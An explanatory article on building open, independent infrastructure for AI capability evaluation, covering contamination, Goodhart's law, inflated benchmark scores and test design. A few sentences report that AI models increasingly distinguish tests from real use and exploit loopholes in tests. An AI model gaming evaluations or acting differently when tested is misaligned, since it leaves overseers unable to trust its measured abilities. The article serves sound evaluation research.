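# Open infrastructure for independent evaluation of AI capabilities

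## What an open evaluation infrastructure is and why it is proposed

An open evaluation infrastructure is a shared system for testing what AI models can do. It includes the test questions, the software that puts them to a model, the computers that run both, and the rules about who sees what and who publishes the results. Its advocates want people outside the AI companies to run it, with enough of it public that others can check the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes for AI testing as organizations that each already do part of this work. It recommends that governments and charitable funders pay for much more of it, outside the leading developers.

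The case for an open evaluation infrastructure starts with how developers report on their own models. A company that releases a model usually publishes a table of scores with it, having chosen the tests, run them and decided which results to include. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Eight of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party. Eight had rerun the rival models under one set-up, while 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Language models classified the reports for the study and a script checked their quotations, so a count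 may be off by one or two.

In a wider survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. This shows that two parties rarely measure the same thing, but not that developers monopolise testing, because the one party is often an outside leaderboard. However, people do not quote the outside scores, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay whose writer also wrote OpenAI's post on the faults of a well-known programming benchmark. Developers accept the need for outside testing, at least in principle. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as critical to safety.

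### One small test

Suppose some chemists write 600 exam questions, each with one right answer, and score a model by the share it gets right. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems, is called a benchmark. To run the test, the chemists need a harness, which is all the software around the model: the prompt, any tools such as a calculator, the limits on time and length, and the program that marks the answers. If they post all 600 questions on the web, the next model's training data may well contain them. This is called contamination, and it lets a model recall an answer it could not have worked out. So the chemists post 100 questions as samples and keep the other 500, called the held-out set, from developers.

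Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the term for both changes to the model, such as further training, and changes to its use through prompts and tools. Developers can fairly argue for running their own tests because they know their models best. Some models are also trained to work with a particular harness, so an outside evaluator using a standard one may get weaker performance from them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* accepts this argument and proposes that an outside body test models with both the developer's set-up and the standard one, and report both results.

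Suppose a model answers 400 of the 500 held-out questions correctly, a score of 80%. A different 500 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score, because the model would answer a few more or a few fewer of them correctly. This variation is called sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate, so the margin of error here is about 3.5 points either way, and halving it would take four times as many questions.

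The survey by Reuel and colleagues compared scores where several organisations had published comparable results, and in 94 of 181 groups the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Differences in harness surely explain many of these gaps. But the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so some of the 94 differences may be due to chance.

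The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in the world. It attributes this gap to three limits. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named for, for instance because a model can reach a multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, good scores do not carry over to real use. In one study the report cites, models tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, nobody can foresee every way a model will fail once millions of people use it. The report adds that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, and that outsiders rarely learn what a model was trained on.

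The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and its capability scores are out of date. The three limits are less dated because they concern the tests more than the models. Independence alone cannot fix them, since an outside body that honestly runs a bad chemistry test will still publish a score that measures very little.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government might notice that prices rise with some measure of the money supply and try to control that measure. Banks and borrowers then find other ways to lend and pay, and the measure stops tracking prices. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a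 good measure. In AI testing, the measure is the score and the target is a place at the top of the rankings. Gaming is anything that raises the score without raising the ability it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens. The most basic is called regressional. Suppose the measure is *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the thing one cares about. Choosing the highest *M* selects partly for high *G* and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's true quality is predictably lower than its score. The sampling error above is enough to produce the effect. If ten versions of a model each have a true rate of exactly 80% and each answers its own set of 500 questions, the best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average. A developer that publishes only that score has gained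 almost three points without improving anything. Researchers who studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built on users' votes, found developers trying out several private versions in much this way. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no choice of measure avoids the regressional effect, but testing the winner again on fresh questions does show how large it is.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When the errors have a much heavier tail than the goal does, so that a few of them are enormous, a higher *M* can go with a lower *G* among the very highest scores. A score capped at 100% cannot strictly have such a tail, but contamination still looks more like the heavy-tailed case than the bell curve, since it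 may leave most models' scores unchanged and greatly raise those of one or two, which will then rank near the top.

The extremal variant appears when selection pushes scores into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. If the answer key for the chemists' test is wrong on 5% of the questions, a better chemist still gets a better score between 40% and 80%, but scoring above 95% requires reproducing some of the key's mistakes. The easiest way to do that is to have seen the key.

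Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks on two different tests, but the marks on one then become a poorer guide to the marks on the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because having more to say makes an answer both longer and better. Training that rewards length then produces longer answers of the same quality.

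The adversarial variant requires a second party that has its own aims and knows what the measure is. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In AI testing, the second party is usually a developer that trains on close copies of the test questions because customers read the ranking. It can now also be the model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate a measure, but warned that this could change. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

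*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional effect is largely not what the original law was about. Both objections seem right as a matter of definition, but the division is still useful to someone building a test because the two problems need different remedies. Adding questions reduces the regressional effect but doesn't help if the developer has seen the questions. Preventing that requires someone other than the developer to keep the questions secret, which makes the problem institutional as well as technical.

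### Open, independent and diagnostic

"Open" can describe the questions, the code, the results, the right to take part, or the governance, and a project may be open in some of these ways and closed in others. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark of research-level physics that keeps the answers to its 70 test problems secret but lets anyone submit a model's answers to a public grading server. The server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, at most ten times a day per account, and returns one overall score, which makes it hard to work out the answers one at a time. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of evaluation results that is open in other ways. Outsiders contribute and review records, and proposals to change the format go through a community process, though a core group of maintainers makes the final decision on disputes.

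Publishing test questions is a riskier kind of openness than others, because the questions can contaminate models' training data. According to UK AISI, the British government's institute for AI testing, Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are as transparent as they can be about purpose and method but withhold sensitive material such as questions on biological weapons or hacking. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a private benchmark gives its keeper sole control over the questions, the scoring and who can take the test. The paper still favours secret questions, but proposes that a network of outside validators oversee the keeper and that old questions be published once they are retired.

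"Independent" also covers who pays, who decides the method, and who decides what to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as the freedom to judge and to publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds two conditions, the practical ability to run and repeat the tests and enough institutional stability to carry on. An evaluator that publishes whatever it likes but runs on free computing credits a developer can withdraw meets only part of this definition. AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, checks whether an individual evaluation had adequate access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about method.

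An open evaluation is not necessarily independent. In a 2025 international exercise on testing AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and was credited as a co-author. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. Kenya could take part, but nothing shows that it could have repeated the test by itself. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that controlling a test's design without controlling the resources it runs on never gave more than partial independence. Protecting independence can also reduce openness, because a body that lets anyone join its committees must admit developers' staff, and excluding them makes it less open.

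A diagnostic test shows which abilities a system has or lacks, and under what conditions, whereas a ranking only puts systems in order. Two models can both score 80% on the chemists' 500 questions, one by missing scattered questions across topics, the other by failing all 100 on reaction rates and getting everything else right. They would rank equally, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for a laboratory. Wohnig and colleagues therefore want separate scores for each field alongside any headline number, although each subscore is less precise because it rests on fewer questions. Varying the conditions can be as informative as dividing the subject matter. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell once researchers inserted irrelevant information, a weakness not visible in the plain score.

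Combining open infrastructure with private test questions for diagnosis has a precedent. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues turned an audit of software that identifies names in text into a reusable test and released the infrastructure as open source. The test reports aggregate findings and protects the underlying data, with the stated aim of preventing Goodhart's law from reducing its "diagnostic capacity".

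### The six parts

Adan and colleagues use "infrastructure" to mean computing power, access to models, test data, tools for running and scoring evaluations, and the funding and institutions that keep these available. Publication, which they discuss under independence, is a sixth part. A developer that controls any one of the six can undo much of the work put into the others.

1. Test items. Somebody has to write them, check the answers, keep some of them secret and replace them when they leak or become too easy. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer tells them apart.
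2. Access to models. This can mean the public service, a version from before release, or the model's inner workings. The developer grants it. Coefficient Giving warns that outside evaluators already face tight limits and that stricter security will make access harder.
3. A place to run the test. On the developer's computers the developer can read the questions, and on the evaluator's computers the evaluator holds a copy of a very valuable model. Researchers have piloted a double-blind arrangement that hides each side's secrets from the other.
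4. Scoring. This includes the harness, the marking program, the number of attempts each model gets and the margin of error.
5. Publication. A bare score is not enough for anyone to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of those settings and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average.
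6. Governance. Someone must decide which tests count, find the money, hear complaints and withdraw results that turn out to be wrong. *Every Eval Ever* treats evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which everybody needs and no single organisation has enough reason to build alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) draws the conclusion that the public should pay for it, through institutes on the model of national standards laboratories, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they test.

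## How benchmark scores get inflated

A developer can raise a benchmark score without improving its model in six ways: training on the questions, tuning to the test's style, entering many versions and publishing the best, picking which benchmarks to report, changing the harness, or testing a different model from the one it releases. Some of these are deliberate, while others happen even to developers who are trying to avoid them. Test designers have to guard against all six because nobody can tell from a score alone how it was achieved.

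### Training on the test questions

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination raises scores by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and the test set contains 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Models that saw ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models that saw none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum, and larger models gained more from a given number of copies than smaller ones.

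The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to near zero, the level of clean models. But clean models of this size can't do competition mathematics at all, so the experiment doesn't show how memorisation and real ability combine in a more capable model. The threshold of 100 copies may also differ for commercial models, which are far larger.

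A model can partly memorise a test before this shows in its score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured each model's loss on the correct solutions, which falls as the model assigns those solutions higher probability. They fitted the curve *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^*α*, where *C* is the computing power spent on training and *E* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. For clean training data, the floor was 3.59. Nearly every contaminated model got below it, even with a single copy of the test in its data. If the curve holds, one copy lowered the loss further than any amount of training on clean data could, but the curve was fitted to five small model sizes. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, because the copies then made up a smaller share of the training data.

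### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of programming ability, and its decline shows the effects of both contamination in commercial models and faulty marking. In each of its 500 tasks, the model has to fix a bug described in a real report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each problem. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

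OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests rejected any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never named. The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower, but those 82 problems alone are about 16% of its 500. If nobody could solve them without inside information, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

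OpenAI also found that models had information about the tasks beyond what they were given. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. In one case, the Google model needed only the task's ID to do this.

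The flawed tests and the leaks made each other worse. When a test demands an unstated function name, even a skilled model will usually fail unless it remembers the name. These problems were also the ones left over once models had solved the sound ones, so the last few points on the scale increasingly depended on memory, which is the extremal version of Goodhart's law. OpenAI did not estimate how much the leaks raised scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but described that benchmark as "not perfect".

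### Tuning to the style of a test

A developer that never sees the actual questions can still train on similar ones. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts these votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of head-to-head matches. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

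*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that developers can train for the Arena even though its users can ask anything. The study used records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. One reason is that some prompts recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappearing word for word in January 2025. A developer that has seen many of one month's prompts therefore knows something about the next month's.

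Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. This was partly because the Arena showed some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. The Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The organisers' reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, defends showing the best models more often as a better experience for users. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to Singh and colleagues' figure of 38.6% for open-weight and fully open-source models combined.

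To measure how much Arena data improves scores, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the final training data, and the copies were otherwise identical. They were tested on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with another language model judging the answers in place of human voters. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent model, while the 30% and 70% copies won 42.7% and 49.9%. Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

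LMArena objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human votes, so it cannot show a gain on the Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, because ArenaHard closely reproduces the Arena's ranking of existing models but may not do so for models trained on Arena data. It is also debatable whether the gain was gaming at all. The trained models may have become better at the kind of thing Arena users ask for, which a multiple-choice exam would hardly register. In that case, the higher score would accurately measure what Arena users like, and would mislead only the many people who read the ranking as a measure of general ability.

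### Publishing the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues also found that developers tested unreleased versions of their models on the Arena under code names. They counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from universities on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. A developer could see all the results and make public only the version that scored best.

The two sides disagreed widely about how much picking the best of several scores inflates the result, but the basic calculation is simple. Suppose a developer enters *n* equally good versions, and each measured score has an independent chance error with standard error *σ*. On average, the highest score will be *mσ* above the true level, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *m* is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Entering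 27 versions would therefore have raised Meta's best score by an average of two standard errors even if all the versions had been identical. On the chemists' test, that would turn a true 80% into a published score of about 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for the best of ten.

On the Arena, a score's standard error depends on how many votes the model has received. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the organisers, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. This random error is also why choosing the higher score inflates the result. Each margin was about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points and a gain of about 20 points from choosing the best of 27 versions. LMArena's analysis gives a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 versions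 after 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27.

Both results are far below the simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These cannot both be right, since entering more versions cannot reduce the gain. LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves. A gain of 10 to 20 points seems more plausible, and is enough to pass several rivals where the leaderboard is crowded.

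LMArena also argued that the gain fades as new votes arrive. The lucky error does fade, and counts for only half as much once a model has collected as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it. But real versions also differ in their true ratings. If those ratings have standard deviation *τ*, the winner's expected lead over the average version is *m*√(*σ*² + *τ*²), and a fraction *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of that lead is real. With *σ* and *τ* both at 10 points, the best of 27 would lead by about 28 points, and half of that lead would be real and would not fade with new votes. LMArena considers this half a good thing, because the Arena has helped a developer find its best model. It is a good thing if the goal is to measure voters' preferences, but less so if the winning version mainly has more attractive formatting.

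Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained from testing the 27 versions, because Singh and colleagues could not see the versions' final scores. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena, as the paper discloses, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena maintains that any developer may test as many versions as LMArena has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it tested nine for Cohere. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew this was allowed. They asked the Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions at a time. LMArena promised a milder measure, which was to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel.

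### Choosing which benchmarks to report

Developers can select among benchmarks in the same way. If two models are equally good, each will score higher than the other on about ten of twenty benchmarks by chance, and each developer can publish only the results that favor its model.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Anyone comparing two new models from their launch pages would often have found few benchmarks in common.

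Developers also changed how they described what a benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to test its own models. Developers also kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions, yet more than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report.

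These figures are consistent with cherry-picking but do not establish it. The 139 models include some that make images, audio or video, which need different benchmarks. Counting benchmarks also gives one that appeared in a single announcement the same weight as one that appeared in dozens. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents where developers may report less flattering results. Measuring the selection directly would require the scores that developers obtained and left out, which no outsider has.

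### Changing the harness

In 2025 an outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, reran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter (2025) wrote in a blog post that OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

Small changes to the marking program can matter as much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used open-source harness marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong until its developers fixed the error in August 2025. Comparing a score from before the fix with one from after it would have shown progress that had not happened. Even a careful outside evaluator can produce scores that are not directly comparable. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, and that it runs 484 of the 500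 tasks. If a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks and fails all 16 of the omitted ones, leaving those out raises its score from 80% to 82.6%.

### Testing a different model from the one released

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena. The version on the Arena was different from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the Arena version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth place when the organisers switched on a correction for length and formatting. The released model later came 32nd. Neighbouring models often had very close scores, so the drop in rank makes the difference look larger than it was.

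The Arena's organisers called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and announced a rule change. The case involved several of the routes above, since Meta had tuned a model to voters' preferences after trying 27 private versions in the preceding months.

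The organisers could check because Meta had published the released model's parameters, which let them run it themselves. Evaluators can't do this with a model available only through the developer's own service, and Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one on sale.

### Accident and intent

Contamination is the most likely of the six to be accidental. SWE-bench Verified consists of public code from popular projects, which developers train on because it is good training material, and people have discussed the benchmark's tasks widely online. OpenAI found contamination in its own models and published the finding. A model that recites a fix has seen it in training, but this doesn't show whether the developer included it deliberately, since the model could recite it in either case.

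The Llama 4 case is the closest to an admitted manipulation. Meta certainly tuned the Arena version on purpose, but it is less certain that it meant to deceive, because its launch message, also on Willison's blog, credited the Arena score to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental", though nothing there told readers that the downloadable model was different. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises an interview in which Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. LeCun is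 a well-placed witness but probably not a first-hand one, since by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

A more serious accusation remains unproven. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes an anonymous post alleging that Meta's leaders suggested mixing benchmark test sets into Llama 4's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that".

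Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat Llama 4 and OpenAI's initially undisclosed funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as warning signs, but concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Test designers therefore have reason to write rules about conduct that evaluators can observe. In April 2025 the Arena's organisers could say only that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". A rule requiring the tested model to be the released one would have settled the matter without an inquiry into motives.

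## Deciding what to measure and building tests that locate weaknesses

Even a score that nobody has inflated is of little use if the test measures something other than the ability it is named after. A benchmark has high construct validity if a good score on it is good evidence of that ability. Psychologists developed the concept for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model poses the same problem.

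### Faults in existing benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut the list to 522, and 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, an expert answered 21 questions about how its creators defined the ability it was meant to measure, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

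Nearly every benchmark had a weakness. About a fifth had no definition of what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% included error estimates or statistical tests, and only 53.4% included any evidence that they measured the right thing. Reusing old material was common and can cause subtle problems. For example, examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy in a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so a model's score on that exam does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

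The percentages are approximate. When two experts each read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by what their creators wrote about them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed with each other as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves, although benchmarks that test the same ability should agree more closely. Seeing both scores therefore adds little to seeing one. The two abilities may still be distinct, because stronger models do better at most things and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect.

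Some benchmarks seemed to measure the wrong thing. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more similar to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

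The format of a test also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues distinguished between multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and free answers that another language model grades. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

### Designing one test

The chemists from the earlier example might want to test models on reaction rates. They need to turn this topic into an ability, such as predicting how a reaction's speed changes with temperature, concentration or a catalyst, given the relevant facts. This definition excludes remembering the facts and doing the arithmetic, so the test should not depend on either.

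Next, they list everything else that could produce a right or wrong answer. A model can be right because it has seen the question before or guessed. If it can work out a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a model that can solve 60% will score 70%. A model can be wrong because it misread the question, lacked a fact, made an arithmetic error or gave its answer in a form that the marking program rejected.

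The chemists can then write each problem in several versions that differ in one respect only.

| Change to the problem | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same method | Score falls | The model remembered the original |
| New wording or an irrelevant detail | Score falls | It has trouble reading the problem |
| Open answer in place of four options | Score falls by more than guessing explains | It was working backwards from the options |
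| Necessary facts supplied | Score rises | It lacks knowledge |
| Calculator supplied | Score rises | It makes arithmetic errors |
| Any answer format accepted | Score rises | It has trouble with the format |

If a model scores 50% on the plain version, 52% with a calculator and 85% with the facts supplied, its main weakness is missing knowledge. Test designers can remove some of these factors. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose creators gave their own model a calculator but did not include one in the benchmark, so other testers' scores may partly reflect arithmetic skill. They suggest letting models answer with a formula, which the marking program then calculates.

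To find where a model begins to fail, the test also needs problems that range from easy to very hard. The chemists could grade them by how many steps depend on one another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that putting more into each question is an easier way to lower scores, but is misleading. The paper gives the example of a question with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if every answer is right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such questions, although the arithmetic is no harder.

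Finally, the chemists need human scores for comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those baselines had a stated time limit. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether people had two minutes per question or two hours. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any differences between their test and the model's. Human testing can also expose bad questions. If qualified chemists with plenty of time keep disagreeing with the answer key, the key is probably wrong.

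### Estimating a profile of abilities

Plain accuracy counts every question equally. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With *a* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has 88%. Software starts from a table of which models answered which questions correctly and finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain it.

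Suppose the chemists test two models on 100 questions about molecular structure and 100 about reaction rates, all with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1. A model's estimated ability is then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions it answers correctly.

| | Structure | Rates | All 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 correct, *θ* = 2.2 | 50 correct, *θ* = 0 | 140 correct, *θ* = 0.85 |
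| Model B | 50 correct, *θ* = 0 | 90 correct, *θ* = 2.2 | 140 correct, *θ* = 0.85 |

On a harder question about rates, with *b* = 1, both models have a predicted 46% chance of answering correctly based on overall ability. Based on the separate abilities, the predicted chance is 27% for Model A and 77% for Model B.

Item response theory doesn't locate weaknesses by itself. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that if each model has a single ability, the formula predicts that the model with the higher ability will do better on every question. To solve this, the paper places models and questions on a kind of map and adjusts a model's chance of answering a question correctly by its distance from that question. A simpler solution is to fit the formula separately to each group of questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does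 this for eight benchmarks, which gives every model eight abilities.

More subscores are not always better. Desai and colleagues describe a way to check whether two subscores are worth reporting separately. They hid a fifth of the models' results on a pair of benchmarks, then predicted the hidden results twice, once from one shared ability and once from a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.062 for refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge.

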